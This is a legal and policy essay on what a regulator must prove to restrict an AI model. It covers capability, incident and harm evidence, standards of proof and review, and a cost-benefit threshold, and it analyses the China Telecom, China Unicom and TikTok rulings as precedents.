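# Proof of capability and proof of harm: what a regulator should have to show to restrict an AI model

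## What has to be proved, by whom and how firmly

Governments usually restrict a product after it has hurt someone, but sometimes they act earlier because of what it could do. Regulators have revoked the licences of telephone companies that might open their networks to a foreign state, and have limited chemicals before anyone could count the people those chemicals had made ill. The companies often sue, and judges must decide how much a government has to show about harm that has not yet happened.

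The same problem now arises with general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Developers test these models before release, and some tests reveal dangerous abilities. The question is whether a regulator may act on what a model can do before anything has gone wrong. It became a practical question in 2026, when the US government restricted Claude, the models of the American company Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific synthesis for policymakers, calls this the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, the technology advances quickly while evidence about its risks, and what reduces them, emerges slowly. Officials can act early on thin evidence, or wait and possibly act too late.

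Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to require too much evidence before regulating AI or too little. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a bar leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for better evidence served to delay regulation and protect the industries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts more weight on the danger of requiring too little. It accepts that some uses of AI merit a risk assessment in advance, but warns that relying too much on such assessments would burden firms throughout the economy with paperwork, when laws already punish harmful conduct after the fact. How much evidence is enough depends on what the regulator is trying to prove.

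### Capability, incident and harm

Suppose an engineer blocks the flue of a family's gas boiler, runs it and measures enough carbon monoxide to kill a sleeping person. The reading is capability evidence, which shows what the boiler can do, whether or not it has ever done it. Later, the carbon monoxide alarm goes off one night, the family opens the windows and nobody falls ill. The alarm's log is incident evidence, which shows that a dangerous event has occurred, with or without injury. If a child had ended up in hospital with carbon monoxide in her blood, and the house had no other source of the gas, the family would have harm evidence, which shows that the boiler injured someone.

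Evidence of capability can be very good and still not show how likely harm is. An engineer's carbon monoxide reading may well be more exact than anything a hospital finds out about a poisoning, but it doesn't show how often a flue gets blocked while people are asleep and the alarm has a flat battery. Similarly, a test might establish beyond serious doubt that an AI model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in growing a pathogen, but leave open whether any beginner will try, whether the developer's safeguards would stop them, and whether they could have got as far with a textbook.

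Developers have added safeguards to their models without proof of either harm or capability. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a British institute's analysis of the scientific report, describes how major developers released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A regulator, unlike a company acting on its own product, needs proof to impose such safeguards.

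### Burden, standard of proof and standard of review

Lawyers distinguish three ideas that are easy to mix up. The burden of proof is the duty to prove a point, and whoever bears it loses on that point if the evidence falls short. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. The standard of review is how closely a court checks a decision that an agency or a legislature has already made.

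A dispute over overtime pay shows why it matters to separate the burden of proof from the standard of proof. Sales representatives for a food distributor near Washington sued for overtime, and the company argued that they were "outside salesmen", whom the law exempts. Nobody contested that the company had to prove this. The trial judge, however, required "clear and convincing" evidence, and the company lost. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The company still had to prove the exemption, but only by a "preponderance of the evidence", the ordinary standard in American civil cases, which means more likely true than not. The lower courts still had to decide whether the company could meet that standard.

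"Clear and convincing" is a higher standard, roughly "highly probable", though courts put no official percentage on it. The Court has said it applies when a statute or the Constitution requires it, as the Constitution does when a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital or ends a parent's rights over a child. It may also apply in rare cases where the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual, such as stripping a person of citizenship. An order to withdraw an AI model would probably not qualify on that last ground, because the examples concern people, not companies, and the Court has kept the ordinary standard for civil penalties and for triple damages in patent suits. A developer would do better to argue that the order infringes a constitutional right.

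The sales representatives also argued that employers should have to meet a higher standard of proof because they hold most of the evidence. The Court rejected this because employers also hold most of the evidence in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. AI developers similarly often keep proprietary control over key information, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), a summary by a civil-society project. By the Court's reasoning, this control over the evidence does not change how convincing the proof must be. A legislature that wanted to correct the imbalance could instead move the burden of proof onto the developer or require it to hand over its test results.

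Most restrictions on products begin in an agency, and courts review them only afterwards. Courts often ask whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings of fact, which is a lower standard than the name suggests. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court called the phrase a "term of art" and described the threshold as "not high". The evidence must be "more than a mere scintilla", and a reasonable mind must be able to accept it as adequate support for the finding. Lower courts have placed the standard below a preponderance of the evidence, as a federal court in California did in a 2019 ruling excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, so a judge may have to uphold a finding she thinks is probably wrong.

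Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, claimed disability benefits. An expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that he could do sitting down. She based these figures partly on her own surveys of employers, which she declined to hand over because they were in confidential client files. The Court held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony, though it might count against her in some cases and producing the data would have been better practice. The ruling gives some support to a regulator's expert who reports that a model passed a test for dangerous capabilities but keeps the questions secret to prevent misuse. That support is limited because disability hearings are deliberately informal, and an expert witness in an ordinary federal trial must disclose her data.

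Courts review an agency's policy choices under a different standard, setting aside those that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice a judge asks whether the action was "reasonable and reasonably explained", a phrase that the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation quotes in *Seven County v. Eagle County* from a 2025 Supreme Court decision on environmental review. According to the law firm Fredrikson, the same decision tells courts to be at their "most deferential" towards an agency's predictive and scientific judgments. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition, the Supreme Court's Substantial Deference Standard* (2025) points out that older cases reserved such deference for some environmental decisions and that the Court has now extended it to nearly all of them. But the environmental statute in that case only requires agencies to study a project's effects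 before approving it, and it is far from clear that a court would defer as much to a forecast that took a product off the market.

Courts no longer extend this deference to an agency's interpretation of the law. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was permissible. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now interpret statutes themselves, and though they may consider the agency's view, they may not defer to it merely because the text is ambiguous. The Court also noted that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies work, keeps review of policymaking and fact-finding deferential. *After Chevron* (2024), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, observes that agencies' legal conclusions are therefore easier to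 challenge than their findings of fact. Where Congress has given an agency discretion over policy, the lenient "arbitrary and capricious" test still applies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*.

If a statute let an agency bar any AI model posing an "unacceptable risk", a court would decide for itself whether a bare ability can count as a "risk", because that is a question about the word's meaning. The court would defer to the agency on whether a particular model has the ability, which is a question of fact. A developer's lawyers would therefore be wise to spend most of their time on the meaning of "risk". Congress could prevent much of that argument by expressly leaving the definition to the agency.

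### Probable harm and a probable risk

Under a "more likely than not" standard, a regulator can act on a one-in-ten danger if it has to prove only that the danger exists. It can't if it has to prove that the harm will happen, because a one-in-ten chance falls short of the standard.

US asylum law sets two standards of proof for future harm. In *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), a Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his politics asked for two kinds of protection. Withholding of deportation required her to show that persecution was more likely than not, while asylum required a "well-founded fear" of persecution. The immigration judge had applied the stricter test to both, and the government argued that the two standards were equivalent. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a person can have a well-founded fear of something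 that has less than a 50% chance of happening. It borrowed an example from a scholar of refugee law, in which a country's authorities kill every tenth man or send him to a remote labour camp. Anyone who escapes that country has a well-founded fear of returning, even though his chance of being persecuted is only one in ten.

The refugee in the example still has to prove, perhaps quite firmly, that the authorities really do this to one man in ten. The standard of proof governs only how confident the decision-maker must be about the size of the danger, which is separate from the size itself. The Supreme Court's benzene ruling of 1980 applied the same idea to a workplace chemical. A regulator could almost never prove that an AI model will probably cause a catastrophe, but it might be able to prove that the model probably creates a one-in-a-hundred chance of one.

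The government objected to the lower threshold for asylum, arguing that the more generous protection should not be easier to get. The Court replied that meeting the asylum test only made a person eligible, and the Attorney General could still refuse, whereas anyone who met the stricter test had a right to stay. An AI law could likewise permit a restriction on a modest showing of risk and require one on a stronger showing.

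A party can lose even when the threshold it must meet is low, as *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) shows. Douglas Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador after a hitman shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The immigration judge believed him but found that the facts did not amount to persecution or a well-founded fear of it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts must review that whole conclusion for substantial evidence, including how the agency applied the legal standard to undisputed facts. The agency's conclusion stands unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to conclude the opposite. The holding rests on the wording of the immigration statute, but if courts read an AI statute the same way, the deference would favor the regulator. Once an agency had decided that certain test results amounted to a forbidden risk, the developer would have to show that no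 reasonable official could reach that conclusion.

### How large a risk justifies a restriction

The law leaves open how big the danger should be before a restriction makes sense. A simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose a restriction costs C, counting lost sales, delayed research and whatever else the public goes without. Suppose it would prevent a harm of size H, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Doing nothing then costs p × H on average, and restricting costs C. The restriction pays when p × H is greater than C, that is, when

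p > C / H.

If C is $2 billion and H is $400 billion, the threshold is 2/400, or 0.5%. This is one hundredth of the 50% threshold under a "more likely than not" standard.

The formula gives 50% only when the harm (H) is exactly twice the cost of preventing it (C). The two possible mistakes are then equally expensive. A needless restriction wastes C, while failing to impose a needed one loses H minus C, because the public saves the cost of restricting. This fits the Supreme Court's reason for the ordinary civil standard, which is that it lets both parties "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". In the example, a needless restriction costs $2 billion and failing to impose a needed one costs $398 billion.

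The calculation assumes that the restriction works completely and that somebody knows both sums. Neither is likely. If a rival model offers the same ability and the restriction therefore prevents only a quarter of the expected harm, the threshold rises to 2%. If the restriction works completely but the harm would be $40 billion, the threshold is 5%, and if the restriction also costs $20 billion, it is back at 50%. Two tenfold errors would therefore remove the argument for acting on a small probability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* raises a concern about burdens spread across the economy, which in these terms is a concern that regulators underestimate C, the cost of the restriction. They can also overestimate H, the harm. An official who is allowed to assume a $40 trillion catastrophe needs to show a probability of only 0.005%, and it is hard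 to imagine a test of a model that could distinguish that from zero.

Casper and colleagues want regulation to aim first at finding and studying the risks. A duty to run tests and report the results burdens developers far less than a ban, so a smaller probability of harm can justify it, provided that somebody acts on the reports.

The formula and the legal standard can also give different results. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that a model carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and a 60% chance that it carries none. The average risk is 2%, four times the 0.5% threshold, so the formula favours restricting the model. But a regulator who had to prove that the risk more likely than not exceeds 0.5% would lose, because the chance of that is only 40%. If there were instead a 60% chance of a 0.6% risk and a 40% chance of none, the regulator would win in court, even though the average risk of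 0.36% is too low to justify restricting the model.

### What a quiet record proves

A developer facing such a case will want to point out that the model has been in use for years without trouble. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical article for surgeons, gives a rule for how much such a record proves, taken from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients has had a complication, one can be 95% confident that the chance of one is at most about 3/n.

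The rule follows from simple algebra. If an event has probability r in each trial, the probability of n trials without it is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, n trials would pass without the event less than 5% of the time.

After 1,000 days without an event, the daily rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or roughly one event a year. Lowering that bound to 0.5% a year, as in the earlier example, would take about 600 years without an event. No AI model will have a record that long, and running many copies at once does not straightforwardly substitute for one, because the copies share the same weaknesses.

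The figure 3/n is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero, so the regulator should not assume the worst. If officials used 3/n as the probability of harm in the C/H formula, every new product would fail because it lacked a long history. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds in decisions out of caution can backfire. They recommend starting from a prior, an estimate that draws on everything known beforehand, and then adjusting it in light of the clean record. For an AI model, that prior should include capability evidence. After the same thousand days without harm, the estimated risk would then be higher for a model that showed dangerous abilities in testing than for one that showed none.

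The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the rate stays the same. Ten years of safe running with a clear flue is no evidence that a boiler is safe with a blocked one. An AI model's circumstances can change within a week, when its developer connects it to new tools or a user finds a way round its safeguards. Even deliberate testing has this problem, since evaluations before release do not always predict how a model behaves in the world, as CADE notes. The assumption fails completely when someone chooses when the harm happens. A company that could cut off or spy on its customers, and is waiting until it has a reason to, will have a perfect record until it does so.

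## China Telecom: losing a licence over what a network operator could do

American security officials feared that China Telecom (Americas), the US arm of a Chinese state-owned carrier, might turn out to be a company of that kind. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses carriers, had first let the group into the American market in 2001. Twenty years later, the FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) revoked the company's authority to carry calls and data, mainly because of what the company, and the Chinese government through it, could do to American communications. The company had 60 days to stop. It challenged the order in court, but in December 2022 a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, in an opinion by Judge Edwards.

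### Section 214 and the security agencies

Under Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, a carrier needs the FCC's permission before it operates a line. The FCC must ask whether the "present or future public convenience and necessity" require the service. The FCC treats security as part of that question because national defence is one of the Act's stated purposes. Since 1999 every carrier has had blanket permission for domestic lines, but the FCC can withdraw it from a particular company in the public interest. International service still needs an individual authorisation. China Telecom held two international authorisations as well as the blanket domestic permission.

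When a carrier has foreign owners, the FCC asks the executive branch for advice. It defers to the security agencies' expertise in identifying a threat but makes the final decision itself. In April 2020 the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Defense, State and Commerce and the US Trade Representative recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom's international authorisations. They argued that the threat had changed since 2007, when the company made security promises to the government. Intelligence officials worried most about terrorism in 2007, but by 2019 they named China first when listing countries that posed a threat of economic espionage or a threat to critical infrastructure.

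China Telecom wanted the FCC to meet the "clear and convincing" standard, citing an appeals court ruling on an AM radio licence. The FCC answered that the Supreme Court had since set the standard for such proceedings at a preponderance of the evidence, and it applied that standard. Who bore the burden of proof is less clear. The FCC began by ordering the company to show why it should keep its permissions, and opened full revocation proceedings after finding that it had "failed to rebut" the agencies' concerns. A carrier in that position loses if it stays silent, so it comes close to bearing the burden itself.

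### From ownership to misrouted traffic

The FCC reasoned from who owned the company to what the owner might make it do. Company filings settled the question of ownership. A Chinese government body owned China Telecommunications Corporation, which held about 71% of a company listed in Hong Kong. That company owned all of the American business. The same people held top posts at both Chinese parents. In 2018 the listed parent changed its articles of association to give the Communist Party more control over management. On appeal, as Edwards noted, China Telecom did not deny that the Chinese government ultimately owned it.

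The FCC then cited a 2017 Chinese cybersecurity law that requires telecom companies to cooperate with state supervision and inspection, and a 2018 regulation that lets the police inspect their networks on site or remotely. China Telecom replied that its own managers ran it from day to day and that the US government had taken these laws out of context. But it admitted that its parent could appoint and remove its directors and had to approve certain major decisions. The laws and the company's bylaws were public, but the FCC went beyond them to predict how officials in Beijing would use their powers. It concluded that the company was "highly likely to be forced to comply" with Chinese government requests, without an independent court to protect it.

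The FCC examined what China Telecom was technically able to do through each of its services. The company resold mobile service, so it received records of whom its customers called and when, and it could alter the contents of their SIM cards over the air. It could copy unencrypted traffic on its private lines without leaving a trace. It could also misroute internet traffic. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to advertise which addresses they can reach to neighbouring networks, which choose among the available routes and tend to prefer short ones. A network that advertises a false route can therefore attract traffic that should have gone elsewhere. Data travelling from Philadelphia to Los Angeles might pass through Beijing, where someone could copy or change it without the sender or recipient readily noticing. The FCC thought that the company's 23 connection points in the United States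 made this easier, because American networks tend to ignore routes advertised from far away.

China Telecom did not dispute these abilities on appeal either. But any carrier can divert traffic, as the FCC acknowledged, and many can read their customers' call records. If ability had been enough, the FCC would have had grounds to shut down most of the industry. In the FCC's view, China Telecom was different because it was controlled by a foreign government that spied on the United States. To use this case to justify restricting an AI model, a regulator would need to show something comparable, such as a likely user with a reason to do harm, unless the model's ability was rare.

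The FCC could only predict the last step, that China would actually use the company in this way. The security agencies supported this prediction with intelligence assessments and a series of indictments. In 2018 alone, prosecutors had charged Chinese intelligence officers, hackers and a state-owned company over the theft of secrets about airline engines, memory chips and other technology. The court mentioned no indictment of China Telecom itself.

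China Telecom called all this "mere speculation". Edwards called that argument "specious" and held that the FCC "need not wait for a risk to materialize" before revoking an authorisation. In national security cases, he wrote, officials must often rely on informed judgment because concrete evidence is lacking. When the facts cannot settle the matter, the agency need only say so and identify the considerations that persuaded it. The court was applying the lenient tests that courts normally use for agency decisions, including the substantial evidence test. China Telecom had made no free-speech claim, which might have brought closer review, as it later did for TikTok. The court also did not ask how likely an attack was, so the ruling offers no guidance on how small a probability can justify a restriction.

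Revocation would not remove the danger completely, because China Telecom could lawfully keep routing internet traffic, which does not require a section 214 authorisation. The FCC expected that without its licensed services the company would attract fewer customers and shrink its physical presence in the United States, which "could substantially diminish" its ability to do harm. The court did not discuss this further prediction about whether the restriction would work.

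### Whether the company had to do something wrong

China Telecom told the FCC that every earlier revocation under section 214 had involved alleged misconduct. In court it argued that any breaches it had committed were not "egregious" enough to justify revoking its authorisations. The complaint has some force, because a subsidiary can avoid misconduct but cannot choose its owner or control how the US government regards the Chinese government. The FCC replied that its duty to protect the public interest is a continuing one, so it may revoke an authorisation because of facts it learns later, including facts outside the carrier's control.

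The court gave two answers. The first agreed with the government that disrupting or misrouting American communications would be "egregious" by any definition, as was breaking promises made to protect national security. The point about disruption is odd, since the company had used the word for past conduct and the court applied it to something that might never happen. The second, better answer was that egregious misconduct had never been the only ground for revocation. Edwards cited three cases, from 2015, 2016 and 2019, in which the FCC had revoked authorisations without officially finding such misconduct. Those cases do not show that the FCC had ever acted against a carrier that had done nothing wrong, so they do not answer the company's broader claim.

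### No live hearing and no need for secret evidence

China Telecom also wanted access to the government's evidence and a live hearing before a neutral judge. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court ruling on due process, a court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedures would reduce it, and the government's own interest. Edwards accepted that the company had a significant interest in keeping its authorisations. But live testimony helps most when a case depends on whether a witness is telling the truth. China Telecom no longer contested who owned it or what its network could do, only the conclusions the FCC drew from those facts, and it could contest those in writing. It had already filed 72 pages of argument with 15 exhibits, followed by another 62 pages. It could not identify anything important that it could have done at a live hearing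 but not in writing.

An AI developer who disputed the facts would have a stronger claim to a hearing. For example, if two experts disagreed about whether a test had shown that a model could design a weapon, a judge might learn something from hearing each of them questioned.

The government had also given the FCC classified evidence, some of it from foreign intelligence surveillance. The FCC maintained that the unclassified evidence was enough to justify revocation, and the court decided the merits on the unclassified record alone. The judges read the classified evidence only to check whether any of it might help China Telecom, and they found nothing that would. The company never saw that evidence, so it could not check the judges' finding.

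### How far it was capability alone

The case against China Telecom included evidence of past incidents as well as capability. The security agencies listed ten reported incidents in which its network had misrouted traffic. Some involved US government communications, and the diversions often lasted for months. China Telecom answered that routing errors happen on all networks. The FCC found that American traffic had been diverted to China, but did not decide whether the incidents were accidents. Nobody had to show that anyone in China had read the data. The court upheld the order without discussing these incidents.

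The company had also broken its promises. In its 2007 Letter of Assurances to the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, it promised to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to American customers' records. It told the government in 2016 that it had stored some of these records abroad at times in 2013 and 2014. In March 2021 a shared database still made American records accessible from other countries, including China. The letter also required China Telecom to notify the three agencies whenever it applied to the FCC for anything, and it twice failed to do so. The company argued that this duty covered only "material" applications, which Edwards rejected as a "contorted" reading.

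The court held that revocation was justified by the security risk alone, and also by the fact that the company broke the commitments in its letter. The ruling therefore supports acting on a risk that has not materialised. But the case did not involve a carrier that had kept its commitments, and it is easier for judges to call one ground sufficient when a second is available. The letter was a condition only of the international authorisations. For the domestic one, the FCC relied on the security risk and on a separate finding that the company had not been candid with officials.

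The later cases also involved both ownership and conduct. *China Unicom (Americas) Operations Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (Collins, 2024) describes the D.C. Circuit's unanimous ruling against two more Chinese-owned carriers in *Pacific Networks* (2023). The carriers' ownership posed a security risk, and their misstatements showed that they were untrustworthy.

China Unicom, another state-owned carrier, lost its authorisations for reasons closer to capability alone, since the FCC did not accuse it of violating any condition attached to them. The security evidence included American customer records kept in Hong Kong and staff there who could reconfigure the company's network remotely. But the FCC also found that China Unicom had been evasive during the investigation. The company claimed that only it and its direct parent could see the customer records, but it had not given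 the FCC a confidentiality agreement, which Senate investigators already had, that gave another Hong Kong company access. It also took nearly a year and a half to file a notice about a reorganisation after the FCC pointed out that the notice was missing. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the revocation on both grounds in December 2024. Much of the misconduct consisted of poor answers to the regulator's questions, so a company investigated for what it could do may give the regulator a second ground for revocation by responding badly.

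### Why stricter conditions would not do

The FCC could have let China Telecom stay in business under stricter terms, and it asked whether any would meet its concerns. The company proposed nothing that dealt with its ownership. In court it appeared to concede that it could not "conceivably come into compliance", because the objection arose from changes in American foreign policy. It asked to keep its mobile resale service, which it sold mainly to Chinese speakers, and said the risk of sensitive data reaching the Chinese government through that service was "practically zero". The FCC refused, citing press reports that hackers had spent seven years breaking into more than ten mobile operators worldwide to steal call records. China Telecom received such records to bill its customers, so it would not need to break in to get them.

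Conditions on a licence work only if the regulator can detect a breach or trust the company to report one. The FCC thought it could do neither. Copying traffic leaves no trace, and customers would notice misrouting only if they regularly traced the path of their own data. Even if someone noticed a diversion, they might not be able to tell whether it was deliberate. The FCC would therefore have had to rely on the company's word, and China Telecom had broken two of the five promises in its letter. In December 2020 the company announced that it had joined an industry scheme for secure routing, but the FCC gave this little weight because the Chinese government could still direct the company to misuse its network.

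The FCC made the same point when it revoked China Unicom's authorisations. Collins quotes the FCC as saying that the "underlying foundation of trust" was missing, so the opportunity for effective mitigation was "illusory at best". This seems right for covert copying, which no inspector could see. It is less convincing where outsiders can check compliance without relying on the company, so a developer that lets independent evaluators examine its models would have a better argument for conditions instead of a ban.

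### Whether the FCC had the power at all

The Ninth Circuit split two to one over whether the FCC has the power to revoke certificates, a question China Telecom had not raised in the D.C. Circuit. Section 214 gives the FCC power to issue certificates, refuse them or attach conditions, but does not mention revoking them. Since the Supreme Court had by then overruled *Chevron*, the judges interpreted the statute without deferring to the FCC.

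Collins, writing for the majority, found that the FCC had an implied power to revoke certificates. He relied on *Haig v. Agee* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff, although the statute mentioned only granting and issuing passports. He also thought it strange to make the FCC consider the "future" public interest when it issues a certificate but forbid it to respond to that interest later. China Unicom weakened its case by conceding that the FCC could revoke a certificate as a penalty for misconduct, a power that section 214 does not mention either.

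Judge Bea dissented. He pointed out that the same 1934 Act expressly let the FCC revoke radio licences, so Congress's silence about revoking carriers' certificates was probably deliberate. In *Seatrain* (1947) the Supreme Court had refused to let another agency cancel a shipping company's certificate under a statute with a similar gap. The majority replied that the agency in *Seatrain* had told Congress it did not need the power. Bea also thought revoking a certificate was different in practice from refusing one, because a company that has received permission will have spent money in reliance on it. The majority accepted that such reliance might rule out revocation in some cases. Bea thought the FCC could probably have asked a federal court for an injunction instead.

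Bea did not dispute the security evidence, and said he was inclined to agree with the government about the danger. But he was troubled that the statute provided no test for judging a revocation. At oral argument, the FCC's lawyer could offer no concrete standard beyond the "public interest", which Bea thought too malleable to stop an agency from going too far.

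## TikTok: a legislature's forecast under free-speech review

Bea's objection does not apply to TikTok, because Congress acted against it by name. In April 2024 President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which gave the video app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell it or lose the American market. Closing TikTok would affect what its roughly 170 million users in the United States could say and watch, so the courts had to consider whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech required better proof of danger than the FCC had needed against China Telecom.

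The Act threatened app stores and web hosts with heavy fines if they kept serving TikTok, but it did not forbid anyone to use the app. The fines would not apply if ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture", a sale that, in the President's judgment, ended Chinese control. The sale also had to end any cooperation over users' data or the recommendation algorithm, which picks the videos each person sees. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was making progress. The Act could also be applied to other large apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but only after the President had publicly explained why they were a significant threat.

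### What the government could show

The government gave two reasons for the law. China might use TikTok to collect Americans' personal data, and it might secretly change what they saw.

TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it gathered, which included users' approximate locations and typing rhythms. If a user shared a contact list, TikTok could also read the names, photos and job titles of people who had never installed the app. Chinese law could oblige ByteDance to hand over such data. There was also some evidence of past incidents. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) cites disclosures by former employees that staff had shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could open. China had also stolen personnel files from the US government and financial data on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting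 agency. But neither the D.C. Circuit nor the Supreme Court found that the Chinese government had ever obtained Americans' data from TikTok.

The evidence of manipulation in the United States was weaker. ByteDance developed the recommendation code, and TikTok already promoted or held back particular videos for business reasons, so the companies were able to manipulate what users saw. The government said that both had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand, but admitted it had no specific intelligence showing that Beijing had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The D.C. Circuit suggested that this might only reflect the government's limited ability to monitor, and called it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content on China's orders.

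### Strict scrutiny in the D.C. Circuit

American courts have two main tests for laws that restrict speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. A law fails if some less restrictive measure would work equally or almost equally well. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A court can uphold it even if a less restrictive measure would have been adequate.

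Strict scrutiny generally applies when a law targets speech because of its content. A ban on picketing that exempts labour disputes does this, but a limit on concert volume does not. The TikTok law was hard to classify because the worry about data was unrelated to the videos' content, while the worry about manipulation was about that content. The government had named Taiwan as a likely subject.

In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit assumed, without deciding, that strict scrutiny applied, and still upheld the law on both justifications. Much of Judge Ginsburg's opinion discusses the alternative that TikTok had offered in August 2022. A separate American subsidiary would have guarded users' data, Oracle would have inspected the code, and the government could have shut the platform down in certain circumstances. Officials rejected the offer after more than a year of negotiation because some data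 would still have gone to China, and they could neither monitor ByteDance's compliance nor trust its word.

TikTok wanted further proceedings to test those objections. It said, for example, that Oracle could review the code using standard industry methods, which the government doubted. Ginsburg held that this was a disagreement about judgment, not fact, and that courts should not replace the government's judgment on national security with their own. This made strict scrutiny much less strict than it sounds, because the test requires the government to prove that a milder measure would not work, and here the court largely took its word.

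Chief Judge Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied intermediate scrutiny. He pointed out that the United States had restricted foreign ownership of radio stations since 1912 and had revoked China Telecom's authorisations over the same concern.

### The Supreme Court and Congress's prediction

The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law 9–0 a week later, two days before the deadline (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*). The Court's opinion, *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025), is narrower than Ginsburg's. It assumes, without deciding, that the First Amendment applies, and it uses intermediate scrutiny because preventing China from collecting data has nothing to do with the content of speech. The justices did not rule on the manipulation argument. They concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection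 alone, since the House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data.

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because it could get the same information more efficiently in other ways. The Court answered that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictive judgments, a principle from 1990s litigation over cable television. Legislators often have to forecast events before complete evidence exists. The Court found that even if China had not yet used ByteDance to reach Americans' data, TikTok had given no reason to doubt that substantial evidence supported a reasonable inference that China "might do so".

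The word "might" made the government's task much easier. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to take the data from it because China had more efficient methods. That argument would have mattered a great deal if Congress had needed substantial evidence that China would probably take the data, but it did almost nothing to rebut a finding that China might. Like the D.C. Circuit in China Telecom's case, the Court did not quantify the risk.

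The choice between strict and intermediate scrutiny, which took up much of the argument, did not change this. The tests differ in how important the government's aim must be and how closely the law must fit it. Neither specifies how probable the harm must be, and both courts deferred to the government on that.

### Justice Gorsuch and secret evidence

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately, complaining that the Court had only two weeks to resolve a major free-speech dispute. He had "serious reservations" about whether the law was neutral about content. He was glad the Court had not endorsed the argument about covert manipulation, because journalists and publishers also decide what to run without explaining themselves, which people call "editorial discretion".

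Gorsuch also welcomed the Court's refusal to consider the classified evidence, which the government had shown to the judges but not to TikTok. Normally the government must disclose its evidence so the other side can challenge it. Gorsuch thought there might be a way to give companies a similar chance with classified material, and suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might look into it. The D.C. Circuit had also decided on the public record alone, so the government won in both courts without the classified evidence. That makes it harder for officials in a later case to claim that they cannot defend a restriction in public.

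Gorsuch still found the public evidence compelling and the remedy reasonable. He reasoned that warning TikTok's users would not protect the people in their contact lists, and that the threat of prison in the United States would not deter Chinese agents. The software was also so large and complex that investigators might never detect a breach. He admitted he did not know whether the law would work, since a determined adversary might find another app.

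### Conjecture or prevention

Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, argues in *SCOTUS failed to address whether Chinese access to TikTok data is real* that a law restricting so much speech requires "a real, proven danger, not conjecture". He accepts that TikTok collects a great deal of data and that China could get hold of it. But he finds no explanation of how the data would damage national security, and he doesn't think knowing how many people watch a dance video would do so. The Court listed some uses, including tracking federal employees, blackmail and corporate espionage, but only in a single sentence. The government could answer most of his objection without evidence of actual spying, by explaining which data would serve which purpose and how much worse off the country would be.

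Wang and Lee argue in *The Exception That Persists* that the Court lowered the threshold of evidence. They write that it relied on China's general habit of collecting data about Americans and did not require proof that anyone had misused TikTok's data. They are largely right, but they leave out part of the record. The government also reported that ByteDance had refused to stop sending American users' data to China, where it was used to train the algorithm. It did not prove that ByteDance had passed the data to the Chinese state.

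Wang and Lee contrast the ruling with *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in which a federal court in Pennsylvania blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok and remarked that the government had described the threat in hypothetical terms. They suggest that the change by 2024 was largely political, as a bipartisan majority in Congress came to accept the threat as fact. But the Pennsylvania court blocked the ban because the President had exceeded his emergency powers, so the case is a poor guide to what Congress must prove. By 2024 the government could also point to the failed negotiations and the former employees' disclosures.

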